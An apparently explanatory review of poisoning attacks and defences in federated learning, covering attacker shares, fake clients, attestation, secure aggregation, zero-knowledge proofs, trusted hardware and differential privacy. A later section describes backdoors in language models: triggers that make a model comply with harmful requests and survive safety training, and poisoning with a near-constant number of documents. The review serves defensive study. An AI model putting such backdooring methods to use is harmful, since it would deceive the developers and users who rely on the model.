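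The reviewers retested three defences to see how much these choices matter. With a fifth of the clients malicious and clients training for several steps per round, the trimmed mean lost only a point or two of accuracy on MNIST, but up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

In tests on Fashion-MNIST, they also varied how much the clients' data differed. Without an attack, going from mild to strong differences lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy only from 88% to 86%. Under attack, the same change lowered it from 80% to 59%, and a stronger attack lowered it to 51%. A developer who tested the trimmed mean without an attacker would barely see this weakness.

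The second defence, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from earlier rounds and removes clients whose updates keep differing from the prediction. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it made no mistakes, even when the reviewers added noise to the pictures or labels. On FEMNIST, where each client has one person's handwriting, it missed every malicious client.

The reviewers then designed an attack specifically for FLDetector and tried it in 32 combinations of dataset, training method and attacker share. FLDetector missed at least one malicious client in 30 of them and every malicious client in 20. It also removed many honest clients. In one MNIST test with 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, it kept all the malicious ones and removed about 36 honest ones (45%), which left the server worse off than it would have been without FLDetector.

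These mistakes also affect the third defence, FedRecover, which repairs a model after the server has identified the attackers. Khan and colleagues simulated a detector that missed 30% of malicious clients and wrongly removed 30% of honest ones. The repaired handwriting model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% for an unattacked model. In another comparison, retraining from scratch with only honest clients reached about 80%, and FedRecover about 76% with the same amount of communication.

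Overall accuracy can also hide which clients and classes an attack harms most. Under the trimmed mean, an attack lowered the shared handwriting model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most individual clients ended up below 66%. The reviewers also made a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class had ten times as many examples as each of the others. After an attack, overall accuracy was 48% and accuracy on the common class was still 64%, but the average across the ten classes was only 27%. An operator who checks only overall accuracy could miss that the model now fails on most of the rarer classes.

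### How much damage is left

Supporters of filtering can accept all this and reply that a defence may only need to limit the harm an undetected attacker can do.

The worked example gives this view some support. If a share α of the clients shift every parameter by −0.07, the expected average is 0.01 − 0.07α. Training goes backwards only if α is more than one seventh. One dishonest client in 1,000 would slow training by 0.7%, which nobody would notice.

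This margin narrows late in training, when the honest gradient is small. Once the gradient has fallen to 0.001 per parameter, 1.4% of clients are enough to cancel it. If the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, the model then settles some distance from the best solution, and the attacker cannot keep pushing it further away. This error may be acceptable in a keyboard model, but less so in a model that reads scans.

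Khan and colleagues simulated federated learning with about 342,000 Stack Overflow users, 50 of whom took part in each round. A strong untargeted attack had no effect on plain averaging when the attacker controlled fewer than 2% of users, though elsewhere they give the figure as 5%. Neither this result nor the calculation above covers backdoors.

Combining different checks further limits what an attacker can do. The false update in the worked example passes every distance test but points in the wrong direction. Two honest updates have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, while the false update has a similarity of about −0.14 with each of them. These values vary by only about 0.001 by chance, so a server that compares directions would detect the difference. FLTrust would give the false update a weight of zero, which may help explain why it did so well in the benchmark.

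Averaging each client's updates over time also helps. With β = 0.9 and errors that are independent between rounds, the honest standard deviation falls from 0.07 to about 0.016. Honest updates then lie at a distance of about 16 from the ideal one, while a client that keeps shifting by 0.07 lies at 70 and stands out. A shift of 0.016 would still blend in, but it would lower the average of the five clients by only 0.003, and the model would keep moving forward at about two thirds of its normal speed.

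Karimireddy and colleagues tested such combinations on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them dishonest, and data that differed between clients. They used five kinds of attack, including the one from *A Little Is Enough*. Averaging over time was not enough by itself against the two subtlest attacks, but adding random groups improved almost every rule. With centred clipping, the model was nearly as accurate as one that nobody had attacked.

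The results were less encouraging in the independent benchmark. Centred clipping averaged 62% on CIFAR-10 under model poisoning, compared with 69% for the simple median. Random grouping, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues combined with Krum, averaged 41%, the lowest of the defences that ran successfully. Krum also did poorly with grouping in the original tests, so grouping might have done better with a different rule. An operator therefore has to test the exact combination it plans to use, on data as varied as its clients' data and against attacks designed for that combination.

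## How many clients can an attacker control?

Researchers who report breaking a defence have usually let the attacker control 20% to 50% of the clients. Those who consider the danger small assume 0.1% or less. The two groups disagree more about what share an attacker could really control than about what an attack does at a given share.

In a simulation with 100 clients, a quarter of them is 25. Shejwalkar and colleagues calculate that a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. They estimate that a phone an attacker could buy and modify costs about $25, which puts the total above $6 billion. Their own limit for model poisoning, 0.01% of clients, would be 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million. A government could afford that, so the limit makes more sense as a guess about what an attacker would find worth paying for than as the most an attacker could control.

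### What random selection does to an attacker

The attacker also has to wait for the server to pick its phones. If it controls a share s of a very large number of clients and the server draws n of them per round, the chance that at least one of the attacker's clients takes part is about

**1 − (1 − s)ⁿ**

For a billion phones, with 1,000 drawn per round, this gives:

| Attacker's share | Phones | Average number drawn per round | Rounds with at least one |
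|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 million | 250 | Practically all |
| 1% | 10 million | 10 | Practically all |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| A single phone | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |

Someone with a single phone has only about a 1% chance of taking part at all, even over 10,000 rounds.

The table assumes that every phone is equally likely to be picked, but a server may consider only phones that are charging, idle and on wi-fi. If all of the attacker's phones qualify at a given moment but only a tenth of honest phones do, the attacker's share of the draw is about ten times its share of installations. An operator should therefore estimate the attacker's share of eligible phones.

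In the study that introduced TFLlib, Chen and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue that many published attacks are unrealistic. They take 100 clients, of which the server draws ten per round, and calculate that an attacker needs at least 71 of them to have four or more drawn with 99% probability. If the attacker controls M clients, the exact probability is

**1 − Σⱼ C(M, j) · C(100 − M, 10 − j) / C(100, 10), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, 3**

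where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This comes to 98.9% for M = 68 and 99.1% for M = 69, so the attacker needs 69 clients. The answer is 71 only if the server can draw the same client twice in one round.

That correction is minor, but the requirement is very strict. An attacker who controlled only 20 of the 100 clients would still have four or more drawn in about 11% of rounds, and model replacement needed only one client in one round.

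Chen and colleagues' second calculation, for an attack that lasts five rounds in a row, has a more serious problem. Since the server draws a tenth of the clients each round, they give the chance as 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and call such an attack almost impossible. But that is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row, and an attacker with ten clients doesn't need the same one to be picked each time.

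The chance that the server draws none of those ten is C(90, 10) / C(100, 10), or 33%, so at least one takes part in 67% of rounds. The chance that this happens in five given consecutive rounds is 0.67⁵, or about 13%. If any five consecutive rounds will do, the attacker completes such a run after about 19 rounds on average. Ten clients in 100 is the top of the range that Chen and colleagues consider practical.

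Chen and colleagues' conclusion does hold for a very large phone system, so they are probably right about phone keyboards. They are wrong about the simulation they used to support it. An attacker who controls 0.01% of a billion phones takes part in 9.5% of rounds, and the chance of taking part in five given consecutive rounds is about 0.0008%. The average wait for five in a row would be about 140,000 rounds, far longer than the training run.

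### Compromised phones and fake ones

The discussion above assumes that the attacker already controls some share of the clients. How hard that share is to get depends on whether the attacker breaks into real users' phones or creates fake clients.

Taking over real phones and keeping control of them is expensive. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider an attacker who buys and modifies phones, pays for access to phones that someone else has already hacked, or gets malicious code into a popular app. The attacker then has to evade antivirus software and Android's own abuse checks, and keep the code working as the target app's training program changes. They argue that engineers capable of this could use the same access for bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of phones, but could probably also control the server, and so would not need false updates.

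Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, reply that an attacker doesn't need to take over real users' phones. Free software can emulate several Android phones at once on an ordinary computer. The attacker fully controls them and has no security software to evade. A fake client has no real user's data, but it receives the shared model whenever the server picks it. In one experiment on shopping records, adding 10% fake clients reduced accuracy by 32% when the server combined updates with the trimmed mean, even though the server knew how many fake clients to allow for.

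A later attack called PoisonedFL did far more damage. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. The server drew 10% of clients per round. The attacker saw only the shared models that the server sent out. It had no genuine data or updates and did not know which defence the server used. It aimed to make the model worse in general.

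The experiments covered plain averaging and eight defences, including Krum's averaging version, the median, FLTrust and FLAME, on five datasets, for 45 combinations in all. In 29 of them, the final model did about as badly as random guessing, or worse. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 34–38% to 80–90%. The smallest increase in any combination was 16 percentage points. These results are strong evidence against relying on the defences alone.

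The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* also reports that the result hardly changed when the server sampled anywhere from 1% to 100% of clients. Fake clients make up the same average share of each round regardless of the sample size, so an operator can't solve the problem by sampling more or fewer clients.

But the fake clients made up a sixth of the total. To match that ratio in a system with a billion genuine phones, an attacker would need 200 million fake ones. In a new app with 1,200 genuine users, the attacker would need only 240. Fake clients are therefore a much more plausible threat to a small or new system than to Gboard, unless the operator has a way to keep them out.

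### What attestation can check

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can stop an attacker from running millions of fake accounts. They argue that an operator who can't should fix that before using federated learning. Their estimate of 0.01% is compatible with Xie and colleagues' experiments because the two rest on opposite assumptions about who can join.

The usual safeguard is remote attestation, in which a device proves to a server that its hardware and software are genuine. Google's system, described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), uses attestation because Google wanted people to take part anonymously, which ruled out checking their user accounts. Attestation helps restrict training to genuine Android devices and apps without identifying their owners. The paper claims only that this gives "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices.

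*Project Florida* (2023) describes a similar check in another federated learning service. Before joining, a device must provide a certificate describing its hardware, software and configuration, and a trusted third party verifies it. The service has ready-made checks for Google's and Huawei's integrity systems. But its client software also supports Python, .NET and JavaScript, and an operator who admits ordinary computers would need another way to tell whether fifty clients belong to one participant.

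Effective attestation would block emulators and force the attacker to pay for real phones again. It should also restrict the attacker to data poisoning, because an unmodified phone runs the official training program.

Attestation doesn't show whether the text typed on a phone is genuine, though. An attacker could pass the check with 1,000 real phones and type the same false phrase into all of them, or find a way to alter a phone's training program without failing the check. Checking identities would make it harder for one person to run many phones, but it would sacrifice the anonymity that Google wanted to keep. None of these papers measures how many fake or modified clients get past attestation in a live system, which is the number most needed to resolve the dispute.

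### Hospitals, banks and open training runs

Random client selection does not protect a federation of five hospitals, and compromising one hospital gives an attacker control of 20% of the clients, a share that would be unrealistic in a federation of phones. The risk depends on the chance that an attacker compromises at least one hospital.

Suppose each organisation has an independent 1% chance of being compromised during a project. With five members, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, and each member supplies a fifth of the average. With 100 members, the chance rises to about 63%, but each member supplies only a hundredth of the average.

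Members of such a federation are bound by contracts, which reassure Shejwalkar and colleagues, and often go through checks before they join. Xie and colleagues concede that these checks make fake-client attacks harder to carry out, and a fake hospital would certainly be difficult to set up. A contract does not stop someone who has broken into a real hospital's network, but it gives the other members a known organisation to call when an update looks odd.

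Filters are also less useful in small federations. Krum needs at least five members to tolerate one attacker, and Bulyan needs seven. A federation of two banks is too small for either filter, because neither bank can outvote the other.

Open training of language models over the internet involves few participants, and no contract binds them. Covenant-72B used about 17 updates in a typical round, so one accepted participant supplied about 6% of the average. Fake participants are harder to run there than on a phone system, because each needs expensive hardware and has to submit useful work.

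A participant's share can also be a poor guide to its power if the trainers split the model by layers. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) divided a language model with about one billion parameters into four stages, each run by a different participant. The participants fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. One dishonest participant ran the second stage and saw neither the model's input text nor its output text.

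That participant still planted a backdoor. When a harmful request included a trigger word, the finished model complied 94% of the time, compared with about 20% for a model trained without the attack. The attack barely affected performance on the finance task. After additional safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests.

The attacker held a quarter of the layers, and nobody else had a copy of them, so averaging could not dilute its changes. Having several participants run each stage, as in the SENTINEL experiments, would at least give the others something to compare. The test covered one small model and one dataset, and the attacker knew the original model and which layers it held. The test shows that such an attack is possible, but gives little idea of how well it would work on a model the size of Covenant-72B.

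### Is share the right measure?

The share an attacker controls may also be the wrong measure for backdoors that come from poisoned data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported the largest test of this so far in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Counting repeats and variations in the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models.

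With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training text, the largest model should have been much harder to poison.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

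Anthropic describes the gibberish attack as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether this finding holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training data, since someone who can place one poisoned web page can make it longer.

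In federated learning, the number of poisoned updates that reach the model depends on the share of phones the attacker controls, so it would be a mistake to conclude that 250 phones can poison a keyboard. A developer who trains a model on a fixed collection of text normally uses all of it, so all 250 documents reach the model however much clean text surrounds them. A federated server receives no updates from most phones. In 10,000 rounds of 1,000 phones, it collects ten million updates. For 250 of those to come from the attacker, the attacker would need to control about 25,000 of a billion phones, or 50,000 of two billion.

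Averaging also dilutes each phone's update, however many bad examples the phone holds. Souly and colleagues found that packing more poisoned examples into each training step made the attack less efficient. They suspect the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. If so, one phone with thousands of false sentences would be less effective than many phones with a few each.

In their instruction-tuning experiments, Zhao, Hu and Liu found that it also matters how the poisoned examples are spread among clients, which a count of those examples doesn't show.

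The finding applies better to hospitals. Every hospital takes part in every round, so one hospital's poisoned records keep influencing the model even as others recruit more patients. A few hundred bad records could therefore do harm even if the federation has millions of good ones. But the other hospitals' updates dilute the poisoned hospital's contribution, and nobody has shown that 250 records, or any other fixed number, would be enough to poison the model.

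Share remains a sensible measure of attacks that make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which a known share ε was corrupted, and measured the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text. The results approximately followed

**Δ ≈ C · εᵃ**

where C and a are constants fitted to the data. If a were 1, cutting the share of bad text to a tenth would cut the damage to a tenth. If a were 2, which they prove is the usual value when the training loss changes smoothly with the share of poison, it would cut the damage to a hundredth. The fitted exponent was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the length of training. Either way, less poison meant less damage. This supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' use of share in their study of untargeted attacks.

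For backdoors, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that neither the attacker's share nor count is enough to predict success, because adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. The researchers first told a language model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

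Their explanation is that training only on poisoned examples doesn't teach a model to connect the unusual behaviour with the trigger, because every example contains the trigger. Clean examples of the same task provide the contrast. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

The attacker still needed enough poisoned examples. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on obsolete bird names to make it talk like someone from the 19th century whenever the prompt mentioned Michael. It did so in 77% of its answers with 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, but in 8% with 100 poisoned examples and the same total.

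Clarke and colleagues did not test federated learning, where different clients train on the clean and poisoned data and the server averages the results. The contrast might be weaker there, or the dishonest client might have to supply it from its own data. But honest clients hold the kind of clean, similar data that strengthened the backdoor in these experiments, so an operator can't assume that recruiting more honest clients will dilute a backdoor.

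## Can updates be both private and open to inspection?

Krum, FLTrust and most other filters need access to each client's update, but an update can reveal private data. Gradient inversion can sometimes recover a training picture, and text may leak more easily. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that a word-prediction model usually has some parameters that change only if a particular word occurs in the training text. Anyone who sees a phone's update can therefore work out which words its owner has recently typed.

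Their solution, secure aggregation, gives the server the sum of the updates without showing it any single one.

### How random masks cancel

Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The method needs whole numbers, so they multiply by ten to get 9, 10 and 11. They also count modulo 1,000, which means that the count returns to 0 after 999. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

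| Client | Update | Mask of A and B | Mask of A and C | Mask of B and C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +370 | +580 | | 959 |
| B | 10 | −370 | | +810 | 450 |
| C | 11 | | −580 | −810 | 621 |

The server adds up the last column and gets 2,030, which is 30 modulo 1,000. This is the sum of 9, 10 and 11, so the average update is 1.0. Each number is random on its own, so A would have been just as likely to send 959 if its update had been 500.

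If C's phone loses its connection before sending anything, its masks with A and B do not cancel. Clients therefore give each other encrypted pieces of their secrets beforehand. If enough clients remain, they can use these pieces to help the server remove C's masks. But if C's message was only late, the server could then unmask it when it arrived. To prevent this, each client also adds a mask of its own. The others will help remove either a client's own mask or its shared ones, but never both.

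The protocol still works if up to a third of clients drop out. With about 1,000 clients and a million parameters, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking.

### What the server can no longer check

Suppose C is dishonest and uses −20 instead of 1.1. It sends 410 instead of 621, and both numbers look random. The sum becomes 819, which stands for −181 if numbers above 500 represent negative values, so the average update is about −6.0. The server can tell that something is wrong, but not which client caused it. With a subtler attack, the sum might look normal.

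The server also cannot clip C's update, measure its distance from the others or compare its direction with a trusted update. The official program can clip updates on the phone, but a model poisoner can skip that step. The server has no record that would justify banning a client. Tests of the combined model, such as BaFFLe, still work.

A client can spoil a round without falsifying its update. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) notes that mismatched masks can make the sum arbitrary, because the original protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct result.

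### Proving that a hidden update is small

The RoFL system restores norm clipping's limit on the length of each update. The client first sends a commitment to each number in its update, which hides the number from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. The client then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the hidden numbers is true without revealing anything else about them.

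To prove that an update is short enough, the client commits to the square of every number in it and proves that the squares add up to less than the limit. It must also prove that each number is small, because a large number's square can become small modulo 1,000. The square of 100, for example, is 10,000, which is 0 modulo 1,000, so an update of 100 would appear to have length zero.

These proofs require a lot of computation and data. For an update of 262,000 numbers, a powerful machine took 157 seconds to produce one and a weaker machine took 514. The client uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of the unprotected update. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client, or more than five hours for 1,000 clients unless it spread the work over several machines. Computation and upload size grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the 2016 word model would need an upload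 of about 1.4 gigabytes per client.

If the limit applies to each number separately, the server can check only a random sample of the numbers. This cut the client's work from 154 seconds to 9, but it assumes that an attacker has to exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of the numbers. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, object to a similar shortcut in another system because large changes to one or a few numbers can corrupt a model.

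ACORN, developed mostly at Google, reduces how much clients upload by using one short commitment for the whole update. In one version, the server detects cheating but has to abandon the round, so one persistent attacker could block training. In the other, the two clients that share a mask must both commit to it, which lets the server find mismatches and exclude the cheater but takes more rounds of messages.

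*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows a much wider range of tests. The server publishes a test that applies to one update at a time, such as a limit on length or a minimum similarity to a trusted update. Each client splits its update, and a proof that it passes, into pieces and sends them to the other clients, who check them together. The server removes updates that fail and learns only the sum of the rest. This works as long as fewer than a third of the clients are malicious.

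With 100 clients and updates of 1,000 numbers, a round of EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds. The researchers had to compress larger updates to make the method practical. Compressing a CIFAR-10 model's 273,000 parameters into 10,000 numbers reduced accuracy by about 7%, and each client still transferred 132 megabytes.

Bell and colleagues compared the systems for a round of 1,000 clients, each with an update of 262,144 numbers. They allowed for 5% of clients to be dishonest and another 5% to drop out:

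| System | What the server can check | Data per client |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Everything | 0.7 MB |
| RoFL | Size | More than 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | Any public test of a single update | 240 GB (extrapolated) |
| ACORN, detection only | Size | 1.0 MB |
| ACORN, with removal of cheaters | Size | 1.4 MB |

At this scale, only ACORN looks practical for phones. The computing each client had to do was also manageable, taking under 80 seconds for 250,000 numbers on a laptop. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version of ACORN that removes cheaters needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages for 1,000 clients, while the system it proposes needs three. Fewer rounds help because the server has to wait for slow phones in each one.

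### A small update can still be false

A proof of size does not show that the client trained honestly. With a limit of 2, client C can send −2 and truthfully prove that its update is within the limit. The false update in the million-parameter example would also pass, because it was shorter than the honest ones. Ma and colleagues say that dishonest clients can still misreport their updates within the permitted range.

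Lycklama and colleagues tested how much this matters for backdoors, setting the limit at 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. The limit stopped an attacker who took part in only one round, including one who used model replacement. When one attacker took part in every round, ordinary backdoors stayed below 10% success, but backdoors on rare inputs reached 50% after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and after 500 on CIFAR-10.

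The researchers conclude that the limit leaves a model poisoner with little advantage over someone who trains honestly on bad data. But such data poisoning can still be enough to plant a backdoor on rare inputs.

By testing direction, EIFFeL could catch some false updates that pass a size limit, including the one in the million-parameter example. But the test has to be public, so an attacker can adjust an update until it passes.

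### Comparing hidden updates

EIFFeL cannot run Krum, because Krum compares updates with each other. An earlier system, BREA, can compare hidden updates, but it reveals the distance between every pair of clients' updates. In the three-client example, the distances are 1, 1 and 2. Anyone who also knows that the sum is 30 can work out that B's update is 10 and that A's and C's are 9 and 11, in some order. Distances reveal much less about an update with millions of numbers, but they could still show which two hospitals have similar patients. BREA is also slow. Based on measurements by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, a round with 250 clients and only 1,000 numbers per update would take over three minutes.

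Splitting each update between two servers reduces the computation needed for the comparison. To hide 9, a client could send 640 to one server and 369 to the other. Each number is random on its own, but they add up to 9 modulo 1,000. The servers can then jointly calculate distances between updates without either seeing one.

This method is private only if the servers do not share what they receive. Lycklama and colleagues report hearing from companies that had struggled to set up such an arrangement, even with an outside non-profit running one server. Su, Bangalore and colleagues (2025), in *SCIF*, point out that when a server is malicious, several leading systems of this type still protect privacy but no longer guarantee that the inputs are valid.

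### Running the check in trusted hardware

Trusted hardware could run almost any filter on individual updates while preventing the server's operator from seeing them. Google's new system, described by Daly and colleagues, has most of what this would require, although its phones upload training data instead of updates:

1. The phone checks a public log to see which programs may process its data.
2. It encrypts the data and attaches the list of permitted programs.
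3. A key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, releases the decryption key only to a machine running one of those programs.
4. The program trains the model and releases only what its published code allows.

Because the uploads are text, a program inside the trusted hardware could check their readable content. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related Google system in which language models already summarise private data inside trusted hardware. A similar model could look for the same odd phrase coming from thousands of phones. Daly and colleagues do not describe such a check. If Google added one, its code would be public, although the system lets an operator load some settings privately.

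The new system also removes an advantage an attacker could have had under the old one. When Google trained a Japanese model the old way, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed, and the server was more likely to pick those that were available often or at unpopular times. An attacker could get phones picked more often by keeping them plugged in all day. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads and used them all equally.

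Clients can use trusted hardware too. Daly and colleagues cite Intel's OpenFL, in which the server checks what program a client ran before accepting its update. If the hardware is secure, this limits an attacker to data poisoning. The approach seems better suited to hospitals, which can buy the right machines, than to a billion phones of different kinds.

The main drawback is that everyone has to trust the hardware. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the approach as moving trust from the server's operator to the hardware and to code that outsiders can audit. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses, including side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing. They have trained only models of up to 10 million parameters this way, and larger ones may need graphics processors inside the protected area.

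### Differential privacy as a defence

Even if nobody sees an update, the finished model can reveal something about the people whose data trained it. Differential privacy limits this by clipping each client's contribution and adding random noise. For any set S of possible models, it guarantees that

**P(model is in S, with a given client) ≤ e^ε · P(model is in S, without that client)**

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The same formula limits poisoning if S is the set of models that contain a particular backdoor. Removing k dishonest clients one at a time changes the probability by at most a factor of e^ε each time, so

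**P(backdoor, with k attackers) ≤ e^(kε) · P(backdoor, with none)**

Suppose ε = 1 and an unattacked model has a 0.1% chance of behaving as the attacker wants. One attacker can raise that chance to at most 0.27%, and five to at most 15%. With seven attackers, the bound is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

Google uses a related measure of privacy loss, ρ, for which the bound is

**exp(−(√ln(1/q) − k√ρ)²)**

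where q is the probability without an attack. The bound applies as long as k√ρ is smaller than √ln(1/q). The best version of Google's new English keyboard model has ρ = 0.215. With q = 0.1%, three dishonest phones could raise the probability to at most 22%, and with six the guarantee disappears.

The bound covers the worst possible case, so it doesn't show that six phones could poison the keyboard. In practice, each phone's clipped contribution is a tiny part of an average over thousands. But the formal guarantee doesn't protect against an attacker with 100,000 phones. Most of the practical protection comes from clipping and from the number of honest clients.

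Noise can also help an attacker, because false updates are harder to spot when each client adds noise before sending its update. In the toy case, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would scatter most honest updates between −1 and 3, so a false update of −1 would not stand out. Goldblum and colleagues warn that attackers can use differential privacy as cover in this way. The server can avoid this problem by adding the noise itself after filtering, but it then has to see the updates before adding noise.

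The noise also makes the model less accurate, and it affects rare but genuine patterns as well as rare backdoors. Better scheduling can reduce the amount of noise needed. For another version of the English model, Google's new system met its privacy target with a noise level of 5.16, while the old system would have needed 9.54 over the same number of rounds.

### What operators use

Google's older system combined secure aggregation, and later a successor called Willow, with noise added across the phones. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes this kind of cryptography as fragile and resource-intensive, which helps explain the move to trusted hardware. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a Gboard model trained using trusted hardware used a third of the previous model's privacy budget. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and people typed just as fast. Daly and colleagues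 do not measure resistance to poisoning.

Apple still has its devices send model updates. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, by Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, describes an app-selection model that Apple trained this way, with privacy guarantees for the aggregation. An Apple workshop (2024) included a talk on PINE, an efficient method for enforcing size limits on private updates, but this doesn't show that Apple uses it. In Meta's Papaya, which Daly and colleagues also describe, devices compute updates and trusted hardware on the server combines them.

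These large operators all protect individual updates or data in some way. But in the study that introduced TFLlib, Chen and colleagues found that more than half of industrial platforms do not use secure aggregation. They argue that servers can therefore often see the oversized updates that model replacement requires.

The finding concerns software features, not systems in use, and refers to five of the nine industrial platforms listed. Two of the five, from Google and Microsoft, are simulators, which have no real users to protect. The other three offer homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers and can also hide individual updates.

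Even when updates are visible, a platform may not check them. Four of the five platforms without secure aggregation also lack a robust aggregation rule. IBM's platform lists both secure aggregation and Krum, but an operator would normally have to choose between them because standard Krum requires access to the updates that secure aggregation hides.

### How much privacy to give up

Some researchers would reveal a little about each update to make checking easier. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that clients openly report the lengths of their updates so that the server can set a sensible limit, and they argue that this barely affects privacy. BREA reveals the distances between updates, which reduces privacy more. Showing the server every update would allow all the filters to work, but it would also expose the words people type.

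Others think limiting the size of updates is enough, at least for phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues' results support this for untargeted attacks. For backdoors on rare inputs, Lycklama and colleagues' attacker had to take part in round after round, which they estimate would require control of more than 1% of clients. If an attacker controlled only 0.01% of phones, the server would rarely pick them often enough. A size limit combined with secure aggregation or trusted hardware therefore seems reasonable for a large phone system, and reading everyone's updates would sacrifice a lot of privacy for the extra protection.

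The balance between privacy and inspection is different for hospitals and banks. A compromised hospital takes part in every round, and size limits failed to stop backdoors on rare inputs when attackers did that. Secure aggregation also hides less in a small group. If two banks train a model together, each can subtract its own update from the sum to recover the other's. Among five hospitals, any four could pool their updates to recover the fifth's.

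Small federations therefore benefit more from inspection and give up less privacy by allowing it. They could let a server that all members trust see the updates, or run the filter in trusted hardware if patients' records are too sensitive for that. A consortium would need only a few machines with this hardware, and its members could agree on the filter's code before training starts.
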